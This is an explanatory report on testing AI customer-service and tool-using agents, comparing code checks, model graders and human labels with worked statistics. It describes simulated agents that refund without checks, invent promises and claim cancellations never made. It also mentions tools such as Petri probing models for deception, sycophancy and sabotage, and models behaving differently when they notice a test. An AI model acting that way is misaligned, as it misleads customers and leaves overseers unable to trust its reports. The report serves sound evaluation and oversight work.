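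More code tests would fill these gaps better than graders, because a live run executes only the lines it reaches. If the payment service never times out in the kettle scenario, the retry code never runs, and a bug that refunds the customer twice can go unnoticed until the first real timeout. Kimi Code did well partly because its developers wrote reusable helpers that imitate valid model responses and tool results, which makes unusual situations easy to test. Xiong and colleagues' own test generator found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the ten systems, 88 of them previously unknown.

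Tests of whole sequences of actions are even rarer. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub. Of these, 137 had conventional tests and 78 had an evaluation, benchmark or adversarial scenario. Only 8 had tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in content that the agent reads) or similar attacks, and few had tests for failures across several tool calls. One such failure is an agent issuing a refund before it checks the customer's identity, where each call is valid but the order is wrong.

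Dai and colleagues counted tests in public repositories and did not measure whether the tests work. Companies may keep their evaluations private, so the figures probably understate how much testing goes on. The figures are better evidence that open-source developers think to test ordinary software first.

### Faults planted in correct runs

Measuring what a grader catches that code misses requires having both judge the same runs and knowing which runs are bad. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this with a simulated support desk for an online retailer. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and finish with a reply that makes only claims the tool results support. The cases include full-price refunds,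 refunds less a restocking fee, expired claims, non-refundable items, orders that belong to someone else and orders already refunded.

In the main experiment, a fixed script plays the agent and always follows the procedure. A program then takes one of these correct runs, makes a single edit at a known step, and replays the edited run so that the tool results stay consistent. This makes every label exact without human annotators. The simulated payment service issues a refund whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as many real ones would, so the agent can break the procedure and still produce the right result.

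The test set contained 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Eight code rules and several model graders checked all 400 runs. Two of these graders used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply-only grader received the customer's request and the final reply, and judged whether the reply resolved the case. The step-checking grader received the whole transcript and had to compare each step with the procedure. The table gives the share of runs that each one flagged.

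| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Eight code rules | Reply-only grader | Step-checking grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 100% | 76% | 100% |
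| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| No fault (false alarms) | n/a | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The rules require, among other things, that every identifier comes from the request or an earlier tool result, that an eligibility check precedes any refund, and that the refund matches the authorised amount. They caught four faults completely. They missed the repeated lookup because no rule required the agent to read the policy, and the invented promise because no rule checked the text of the reply.

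More code could close the first gap. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that required the script's exact sequence of steps, and it caught all 50 repeated lookups without flagging a clean run. But when Mohammadi had a live model handle 60 cases, the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the original rules and ended in the correct outcome. Most of these 27 runs had escalated a case more than once, and 17 had escalated without an eligibility check, which the procedure requires only before money moves. As with CORE-Bench, the rule fitted only one way of doing the job.

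The step-checking grader handled both situations much better. It caught every repeated lookup in the planted set. In a later rerun, it flagged only 4 of the 47 live runs, and all 4 had repeated a call. The clearest thing the grader added to the rules is a check on whether a step served its purpose, without prescribing the whole route.

The check also showed developers where to look. For the five faults that involve something the agent did, rather than stopping early, it identified the exact step in all 209 runs it flagged. It was less reliable at identifying the kind of fault, which it got wrong in 74 of the 257 faulty runs it detected. A team that sorts failures into categories on a dashboard would need to test the sorting separately.

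### Why a detection rate can mislead

The reply-only grader could not have detected that a refund was issued without an eligibility check, because the reply in each faulty run was identical to the reply in the clean run it came from. It flagged 74% of these faulty runs, as the table shows, because it flagged many refund replies in general. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds and 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee.

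Subtracting the grader's overall false-alarm rate of 33% from the 74% would still leave 41 percentage points of apparent detection for a fault that the grader could not detect. An agent can skip the check before a refund only when it issues a refund, and the grader flagged those cases most often. The overall rate is lower because it includes 50 clean runs involving expired claims, non-refundable items or the wrong customer, none of which the grader flagged.

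Mohammadi's solution is to compare each faulty run with its own clean original, a measure called paired discrimination. It can be written as

Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the grader flags only the faulty run, and *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the clean one. Pairs in which it flags both or neither count for nothing. A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader whose flags have nothing to do with the fault scores about 0.

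The reply-only grader flagged 25 of the 50 runs that contained an invented promise, a detection rate of 50%, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 clean originals. It flagged only the faulty run in 10 pairs and only the clean run in 2, so Δ = (10 − 2)/50 = 0.16. For each of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, its Δ was exactly 0, while the step-checking grader's was 1.00.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters is an even starker example. When Mohammadi gave it the step-checking prompt, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its detection rate was 99% and its F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.85, but its paired discrimination was −0.01. The F1 score looks respectable because three-quarters of the runs were faulty.

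Reporting serious and minor faults separately does not help either. When Mohammadi split the faults by whether they changed the final state of the environment, the reply-only grader flagged 84% of those that did and 45% of those that didn't. After pairing, these figures fell to 39 and 5 percentage points, all from the two faults that change the reply. The unpaired figures could therefore mislead a team into thinking that the grader notices most of the faults that matter.

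The plain detection rate was also unstable. In October, Mohammadi reran the reply-only grader with the same model and temperature 0, but on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Detection rates on the four unchanged-reply faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero in both runs, so the lower detection rates did not mean the grader had become worse at identifying these faults.

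A team can collect the same measure with little extra work. For the kettle scenario, it already has a reference reply and copies with one fault each, such as "tomorrow" in place of "ten business days". It should grade the reference reply as often as the copies, and count a copy as caught only when the grader fails the copy and passes the reference reply.

### What the grader sees and what it is asked

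The two Qwen graders differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw, so Mohammadi crossed the two factors and wrote down predictions before running the new combinations. Over the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged, the results were:

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees request and reply | Δ = 0.00 | Δ = −0.01 |
| Sees the whole run | Δ = 0.69 | Δ = 1.00 |

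No instruction helped a grader that lacked the transcript, but instructions still affected what a grader with the transcript caught. A grader that was shown everything but told to judge only the reply caught all 100 refunds made without a check or for the wrong amount, 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy, and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. It caught fewer of the faults that did no visible harm. A shop that cares whether its agent reads the policy needs to include that in the rubric.

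The invented promises were hard for every version to catch. Mohammadi used four sentences, claiming that a replacement would arrive on Tuesday, a subscription had been cancelled, the customer would get a €10 voucher, and a courier would collect the item the next morning. The step-checking grader caught the voucher in all 8 runs, but caught the other three claims in only 1 of 42 runs combined. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The grader went through all six steps, marked the procedure as correctly followed, and gave a confidence of 0.92. By a keyword count, the grader's output mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it in at least 11 of the 41 misses.

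Grading each run three times and taking a majority vote did not help. It caught one fewer promise than a single grading and took 30.2 seconds per run instead of 10.4. In 32 of its 42 misses, none of the three gradings had flagged the run.

This result is a problem for the middle layer, because the shop wants a grader mainly to catch false promises. Anthropic compares layers of testing to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice stops what slips through the holes in the one before. That works only if the holes are in different places. In Mohammadi's experiment, the holes line up for invented promises, which leave the correct refund in the database, break none of the eight rules, and usually get past the step-checking grader.

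Graders may do better with narrower questions. Mohammadi's prompt mentions unsupported claims in the last line of an eight-point procedure and again in a list of fault types. The shop's rubric has separate criteria for extra offers and for claimed actions, and it requires the grader to quote the deciding words. Mohammadi did not test a separate check of the reply. Asking the grader that saw the whole run to judge only the reply raised Δ on promises from 0.18 to 0.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

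### How far the experiment generalises

The zero for the reply-only grader applies to any model, because no model can find a difference between two identical texts. The other numbers come from two small 2024 models that run on a workstation. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well catch a promised subscription that the record never mentions. A team would have to plant such a promise to find out.

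One hundred clean runs is also a small sample. The check raised no false alarms on them, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real runs are faulty, every flag would be correct at the observed rate of zero, but only 55% would be correct at 3.6%.

A more serious limit is that the faults are artificial. Each planted fault breaks one rule at one step, while a live agent's errors tend to build on each other. The 60 live cases, in which the same Qwen model acted as the agent, give some idea of the difference. Thirteen runs broke a rule or ended in the wrong outcome, all by stopping too early. In the later rerun, the step-checking grader had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, but it caught only 6 of these 13. In the other seven, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that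 read like a resolution. The planted version always ended with "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which is much easier to recognise as unfinished.

The live cases are a good argument for keeping both the rules and the grader, although the sample is small, a model graded its own work, and the rules supplied most of the labels. The step-checking grader caught 257 of the 300 planted faults alone and 259 with the rules, so the rules looked almost redundant there. But on the live runs, a team that had dropped the rules would have missed seven of the 13 known failures, and simple code could find those seven by looking for a refund or an escalation.

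### What remains for full behavioural evaluation

Even a very accurate grader can judge only the runs that the team gives it. Suppose the shop's five fixed conversations all pass. If the runs are independent, the method that gave 3.6% for 100 clean runs puts the upper limit on the agent's true failure rate on those conversations at 52%. With 300 passes and no failures, the limit falls to 1.2%. But unless the 300 conversations resemble what customers really ask, that limit is a poor guide to how often customers will get a bad answer.

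Fixed criteria also miss failures that nobody anticipated. The agent could read another customer's address aloud while confirming the kettle order and still meet all four criteria in the refund rubric. Finding such failures takes broader exploration, which some current tools partly automate.

One tool for model-graded checks is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes instructions for a situation to explore, and an "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates the tools over a long conversation with the model under test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that the auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. A separate judge model scores the transcript for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since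 Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a known behaviour occurs, using four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). First, a model works out what the behaviour involves from a description and optional examples. The second stage writes scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, and the third plays them out, with a model simulating the user and the tools. Finally, a judge scores each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7.

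Gupta and colleagues worked at a much larger scale than a graded check on each prompt change. They measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each combination, or 19,200 runs in all. They also repeated 50 scenarios five times each. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave steady results, but those in the middle could score high or low, so a developer can learn little from a single run of a borderline scenario.

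To test whether Bloom detects real differences in behaviour, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to show one of ten odd traits and compared them with the same models without instructions. Bloom separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one.

An elicitation rate does not predict how often a behaviour will occur in use, because the scenarios are built to provoke it and the result depends on which model runs them. For one trait, growing steadily more peppy, the gap between the instructed and ordinary models was about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user and about 6 when other models did. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise reporting a Bloom score with its full configuration. Both tools also rely on a model grader for the final score, so a larger evaluation does not remove the grader's errors.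 On 40 hand-scored transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

In an artificial setting, a model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that version 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Version 3.0 has an add-on, Dish, that can run the tests with a model's real instructions and the real software around it.

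Neither tool would show the shop whether a refund reached the customer's card, because a model invents the tool results. To check that, the shop needs an evaluation that uses a working copy of its database and the payment provider's test system. Short scenarios also miss side effects that can build up over a long task. An agent processing a day's returns might confuse two customers by the fortieth return, or repeat a refund after an interruption.

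Short tests can miss improvements as well as failures. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests allowed only one attempt at each coding problem and missed the gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built an evaluation that runs the model as an agent.

After release, real users provide evidence that simulations cannot. Monitoring shows what customers ask for, but only after they have run into the problem, and usually without a reference label for what the agent should have done. An A/B test, which gives two versions of the agent to different groups of customers, measures real results such as repeat contacts, but takes days or weeks. Complaints come with concrete examples, but few customers complain, and they seldom explain what went wrong. If a customer writes in because the money did not arrive "tomorrow",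 the shop can add a scenario to its graded checks based on a failure it knows is real.

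## How is a grader validated against human judgement?

Planted faults come with exact labels, but they test a grader only on mistakes that someone thought to plant. Mohammadi's step-checking grader caught most of the planted early stops but missed more than half of those made by the live agent. To learn how a grader handles a particular agent's mistakes, a team needs people to read and judge real runs. The team then scores the grader against these human verdicts, which serve as the reference labels.

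### Collecting the labels

The runs should come from every agent version that the grader will score, and they must include enough bad ones. If 5% of the refund agent's runs are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten bad runs, and the shop would have to label about 800 to find 40.

Labelling mostly the runs that the grader flags inflates the detection rate, which is the share of bad runs that the grader flags. Suppose the shop has 2,000 runs, of which 100 are bad, and the grader flags 75 of the bad ones and 190 of the good ones. The shop labels all 265 flagged runs and a random 100 of the 1,735 that passed. Only 25 of the passed runs are bad, so the sample of 100 will probably contain one or two of them. The shop would conclude that the grader catches about 98% of bad runs, when it catches 75%. Counting each labelled pass as 17 runs would correct the bias, but the estimate would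 then depend on the one or two bad runs in the sample.

Looking for failures without using the grader is safer, for example through customer complaints, failed structural checks and runs of older, weaker versions of the agent. The failures customers complain about may be easier to spot than the rest, so the shop should record each run's source and check whether the grader does equally well on each.

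*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) describes a validation study that other teams could copy. The benchmark, developed at Apple, tests agents that act on images, for example by reading an event poster and adding the event to a calendar. A grader reads each run and passes it only if the agent completed the task, got the details right, used its tools validly, caused no side effects and reported accurate information. To validate the grader, Ma and colleagues drew 100 runs at random, 20 from each of five agent configurations. Three experts in tool-calling agents each labelled all 100 as pass or fail, without seeing the grader's verdicts or one another's.

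The experts received the same evidence as the grader, including its instructions, the completion criteria and a list of changes in the database. If they had seen more, some disagreements would have shown only that the grader lacked information. But people who see only the grader's evidence can't tell when it is inadequate. If nobody can open the test mailbox, for example, both the experts and the grader may count a confirmation email as sent when it wasn't. The shop could have someone with full access recheck a few runs to find such gaps.

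Using several labellers takes a lot of time. At ten minutes a run, three people would need a total of 100 hours to each label 200 runs. The machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain recommends finding one domain expert instead, because one person's verdicts are more consistent (cited in Willison, 2024). The expert gives a yes/no verdict on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and writes a critique explaining it. This is a good way to decide what the product should do, and the critiques can go straight into the rubric. But one person's labels can't show whether other people would read the criteria the same way, and if the expert mislabels a run through inattention, a correct verdict from the grader is counted as an error. The shop could have its head of customer service write the rules and two other people apply them independently to part of the sample.

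Labellers will disagree on some runs. In the *MM-ToolSandBox* study, three experts labelled each of 100 runs as a pass or a fail, and pairs of experts agreed on an average of 89% of runs, which means that 16 runs were split two to one. Ma and colleagues used the majority verdict, which gave 44 passes and 56 fails. A team can also discuss the split runs. If one person missed a line in the log, the team should correct the label. If all three read the same line and still disagree, the rubric probably leaves the case open, and the team should keep the individual labels to see whether the grader's errors fall mostly on such runs.

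The team then needs to divide the labelled runs into a tuning set and a test set. The team will edit the grader's prompt to fix disagreements with people, and each edit fits the prompt more closely to the runs it was based on. Only runs not used for editing can show how well the grader does on new ones. All runs of one scenario should go into the same set, or wording borrowed from a tuning run will help the grader on similar test runs. Choosing the best of several graders is also a form of tuning. Ma and colleagues chose their grader partly by its agreement with people on the same 100 runs that they used to report its accuracy, which probably makes the reported accuracy slightly too high.

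During tuning, grading the same run repeatedly can reveal unclear criteria. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent against short statements such as "Agent should enable Wifi" and calculates *z*, the share of gradings that count a statement as met. The variance, *z*(1 − *z*), is 0 when all gradings agree and peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly. A criterion with high variance may need rewording, but low variance does not mean the verdicts are right.

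### Scoring the grader

Suppose people label 200 of the refund agent's runs and find 40 bad ones. The grader's verdicts on the same runs are:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say bad | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| People say good | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The grader agrees with people on 30 + 144 = 174 of the 200 runs, or 87%, but even a grader that passed every run would agree on 80%.

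Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. People call 20% of the runs bad and the grader flags 23%. If both gave out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "bad" on 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of runs and both say "good" on 0.80 × 0.77 = 61.6%, so *p*ₑ is 66.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.662)/(1 − 0.662) = 0.62. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that passes everything scores 0.

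Three other measures describe the errors more directly. The grader flags 30 of the 40 bad runs, a detection rate of 75%, and 16 of the 160 good runs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of its 46 flags, 30 are correct, a precision of 65%. The Youden index is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

Some of these measures depend heavily on the share of bad runs in the sample. In the next table, only this share changes, and the grader's two error rates stay fixed.

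| | 20% of runs bad | 5% of runs bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 87% | 89% |
| Agreement if the grader passed everything | 80% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 65% | 28% |
| Youden index | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When 5% of runs are bad, more than seven in ten flags are false, and developers may soon stop taking them seriously. The grader now agrees with people less often than a grader that passes every run would. Kappa falls by 0.26 even though the grader is no worse, so kappas from samples with different shares of bad runs cannot be compared. A team that adds extra failures to its sample will also measure higher precision than it will get in daily use.

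Forty bad runs give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the grader catches 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval is 59–87%, so it might miss two bad runs in five or only one in eight. The estimate of the false-alarm rate is more precise, at 6–16%, because there are 160 good runs. With 120 detections in 160 bad runs, the detection-rate interval would narrow to 68–82%. These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If all 40 bad runs come from five scenarios, they may show only five different mistakes, and the real uncertainty is larger.

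The *MM-ToolSandBox* study shows how a high agreement rate can make a grader look better than it is when failures are rare. A second grader checked whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly. One person labelled the same 100 runs for this and found 10 bad ones. The grader agreed with that person on 77% of runs, but a grader that passed every run would have agreed on 90%. Its kappa was only 0.14, which Ma and colleagues put down to the difficulty of detecting a rare kind of failure. It flagged 4 of the 10 bad runs and 17 of the 90 good ones, giving a detection rate of 40%, a false-alarm rate of 19% and a Youden index of 0.21.

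Some of this disagreement may come from the labels, because the person passed mildly unnatural conversations, whereas the grader's rubric required natural conversation. Ma and colleagues also point out that few simulated users failed and that removing the runs this grader flagged had little effect on their ranking of agents. Removing those runs is a weak test, though, because the grader had missed six of the ten known failures. With only ten known failures, the confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 12% to 74%.

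### Choosing between graders

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that teams should choose graders by the Youden index. They work at Meta, where graders estimate how often a model does something undesirable, and their argument starts from what a grader does to that estimate. If a share *x* of an agent's runs are bad, the grader will flag

*y* = *Dx* + *F*(1 − *x*),

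where *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. If two agents' true shares of bad runs differ by Δ*x*, the shares that the grader flags will differ by

Δ*y* = (*D* − *F*)Δ*x*,

and *D* − *F* is the Youden index. With the grader from the 200-run example, an agent with 20% bad runs gets 23% flags, and one with 10% bad runs gets 16.5%. The true difference is 10 points, but the grader shows 6.5. A grader with an index of 0 would show no difference at all between a good agent and a terrible one.

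For reporting, Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of good runs that the grader passes. It equals (Youden index + 1)/2, so it ranks graders in the same order as the Youden index but on a more familiar scale. The example grader scores 82.5%, and a useless one scores 50%. They reject kappa for this purpose because it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a team choosing a grader wants to know how often it matches the truth. That objection doesn't apply when a team compares human labellers with one another, since none of them is the standard. The three experts in the *MM-ToolSandBox* study had an average kappa of 0.78, a reasonable sign that the task was clear.

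In one of Collot and colleagues' real cases, 83 of 1,000 responses violated a safety policy. Grader A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 good responses. Grader B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and a higher F1 score, but A has a higher Youden index (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues call B the wrong choice. That may be right for comparing models, which is their purpose, but errors have different consequences in a release gate. Choosing A means catching 16 more violations and investigating 64 more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation would do.

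Even for comparing agents, the index leaves out the noise that false alarms add, and reflects only how much they shrink the difference between agents. In their second case, 200 of 1,000 responses were bad. Grader A caught 50 and flagged 20 good ones, while grader B caught 40 and flagged no good ones. A has the higher index, 0.225 against 0.20, but B is better for comparing agents. By the standard formula, a team that wants an 80% chance of telling an agent with 20% bad runs from one with 10% would need about 1,700 runs of each agent with grader A and about 1,100 with grader B.

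In simulations by Collot and colleagues, the index was a good but imperfect guide. They created 100,000 situations, each with three graders and five models, and checked how often the grader that scored highest on each measure was also the one that best ranked the models. It was 75% of the time for balanced accuracy, 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated graders differed more than real candidates usually do, because their detection and false-alarm rates were drawn at random from 0 to 1, which made half of them worse than guessing.

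Ma and colleagues compared a more realistic set of four graders on their 100 runs. They count a pass as the positive result, so their figures are converted in the table to show how well each grader detects bad runs.

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 96% | 27% | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 82% | 7% | 0.75 |
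| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 96% | 41% | 0.56 |

Qwen has the highest agreement, kappa and Youden index, but Ma and colleagues kept Claude as their main grader because it passed only 2 of the 56 bad runs. They preferred underestimating their agents to overestimating them. The trade looks reasonable on this sample, since Claude caught 8 more bad runs than Qwen and raised 9 more false alarms. If only 5% of runs were bad, as in a mature agent's regression tests, each extra bad run caught would bring about 27 extra false alarms. The shop might accept that for a check on whether the agent reveals other customers' addresses, but probably not for a check on tone.

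The choice of grader also changes the scores. When Ma and colleagues regraded every run with three of these graders, one agent (Qwen 3.5-27B) passed 35% of its tasks with Claude as the grader, 40% with Gemini and 47% with Qwen. The agents' ranking hardly changed. A team that replaces its grader therefore has to validate the new one and reset any fixed pass mark, even if the same agent scores highest with both graders.

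### Criteria that change as people read

All these measures assume that the labellers know what they are looking for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) gave nine developers a tool for writing tests of a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. The developers graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool picked the tests that best matched their grades. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria once they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers at first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs they decided that it was enough for most items to be. One developer knowingly gave an output an undeserved bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades.

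The study's term for this is criteria drift. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to work out their criteria. The study was small and used an old model (GPT-3.5 Turbo), and each developer had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so some of the drift might have stopped with more time. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that it would not stop entirely, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and a new prompt or model produces new outputs.

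The shop's first batch of labels is therefore a draft. The labellers could read 20 or 30 runs, argue about them, rewrite the rubric, and then start again with the wording fixed. Suppose the agent often writes, "The refund can take ten business days, but it's usually sooner." The refund rubric fails a reply that promises the money sooner, but whoever wrote it was thinking of promises like "tomorrow". Once the shop decides how to treat "usually sooner", it has to relabel every earlier run that contains such a phrase, or the grader will look wrong for following the new rule.

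Validation also goes out of date. A new agent version that phrases its promises differently is a good reason to label a fresh sample, even if the grader's prompt has not changed. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week, and says it does not take an evaluation's scores at face value until someone has looked into the details and read some transcripts.

### Disagreements with no right answer

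Some disagreements remain after the labellers have discussed the rubric and corrected their slips. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases where the same person would consider more than one rating reasonable. For example, a labeller might think that "usually sooner" could fairly pass or fail. If the form allows only one answer, the labeller and the grader must each pick one. They may give opposite verdicts even if both would have marked either verdict as reasonable, and the team will record the difference as a grader error.

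A single verdict from each labeller doesn't show how many of them would have accepted either verdict. If 40% of labellers fail a reply, perhaps 40% think that only a fail is reasonable, or perhaps 10% think so and another 30% would accept either verdict and happened to choose "fail". Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying views can be recovered from single choices only if the instructions tell labellers what to do when several ratings fit.

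They tested the practical effect on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with eight commercial models as graders. They chose the best grader by each of several agreement measures, then compared how well those graders did on jobs such as deciding which texts to block. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by the usual measure and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the comparison allowed for texts that people could reasonably rate either way, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's blocking decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

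That figure depends on an assumption about how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The datasets recorded only one choice per person, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values. They measured the rate directly for graders and found that it varied widely. When a grader rated a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the grader. The rate for people probably differs from that of whichever grader a team is testing.

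They prefer to define the doubtful cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. When that is impossible, they suggest asking raters to mark every answer they would accept. For labels already collected, asking about both forms on as few as 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Unlike the "unknown" verdict in the refund rubric, "maybe" does not mean that evidence is missing. Whether the gate should pass such replies is a business decision that the shop must make, and adding labellers would not settle it.

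### Replacing a human annotator

People disagree with one another, so a grader shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. In the *MM-ToolSandBox* study, the average expert agreed with the experts' majority verdict on about 95% of runs, and the main grader agreed with it on 86%. This comparison favours the experts, because each expert's own vote counted towards the majority.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove this advantage by leaving out one person at a time. The test needs at least three annotators and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items. For the refund runs, it would work like this:

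1. Set aside one annotator, say Ana, and compare both her label and the grader's label with those of the other annotators on each run.
2. Count the share of runs where the grader matches the others at least as well as Ana does, and the share where Ana matches them at least as well as the grader does. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether Ana's share exceeds the grader's by less than a margin ε. If it does by a statistically significant amount, the grader "wins" against Ana.
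4. Repeat for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Because a grader is cheaper than a person, the margin lets it "win" while being somewhat worse. Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that over 100 runs the grader's share is 88% and Ana's is 94%. The gap of 0.06 is significantly below 0.2 but not significantly below 0.1, so with the same labels the grader wins if Ana is an expert and loses if she is a crowdworker. Experts get the widest margin because their time costs most, although teams often hire them because mistakes are serious.

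The test was run on six models from 2024 across ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but results also varied within datasets. For example, when rating images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour but had difficulty with shape. Passing on one criterion of a rubric is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt usually helped, while asking the model to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases.

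Other researchers now use the test to justify their graders. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), three graduate students labelled 120 answers, and the grader won against two of the three with a margin of 0.1. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to marking students' answers. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the 103 marking criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed overall. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some will pass by luck, so a team that searches this widely should confirm its chosen combination on fresh labels.

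Rare failures are a more serious problem for agent testing. If 5 of 100 runs are bad, three experts agree on every label, and a grader labels every run as good, the grader ties with each expert on 95 runs and loses on 5. The gap is 0.05, which is significantly below 0.2, and also below 0.1 after the correction for multiple tests. The grader therefore counts as winning against all three experts and passes the test without detecting any bad runs. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, and a team testing for rare failures should use that or measure the grader's detection rate directly.

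A follow-up, *AltRA-Test* (2026), instead tests whether replacing some of the people on a panel with a model lowers the panel's agreement by more than an acceptable amount. It recommends validating the model separately for each task and always reporting how well people agree among themselves, because when human agreement is very low, passing the test does not show that the labels contain a useful signal.

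*AltRA-Test* also warns that such a test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people. The same applies to every measure of human agreement. For example, a confident, well-written reply that claims a refund has gone through may persuade three labellers and the grader even if it has not. When the refunds table or the mailbox can show what happened, the reference label should come from there.

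## How closely do graders agree with people on agent runs?

Published results vary widely. In the best result, a grader and human experts disagreed on 1.5% of criteria, while in the worst, a grader misjudged almost a quarter of the runs it read. The studies differed in the questions graders answered, the evidence they saw and the models used, so a team can't assume that any one figure applies to its own grader.

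### High agreement

The lowest error rates come from *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote. In one, the agent must work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio from files and reply with the figure to two decimal places. Experts also wrote between one and ten true-or-false criteria for each task. The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, judges one criterion at a time. It gets the task, the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed, but not the transcript.

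To test the grader, experts who could not see its verdicts labelled the outputs of three models on 60 tasks, producing 747 labels. The grader disagreed with 11 of them, which gives a kappa of 0.96. It passed 7 of the 535 criteria that the experts had failed (1.3%) and failed 4 of the 212 that they had passed (1.9%). The labels cover only 249 different criteria, each labelled for three outputs, so the sample is less varied than its size might suggest.

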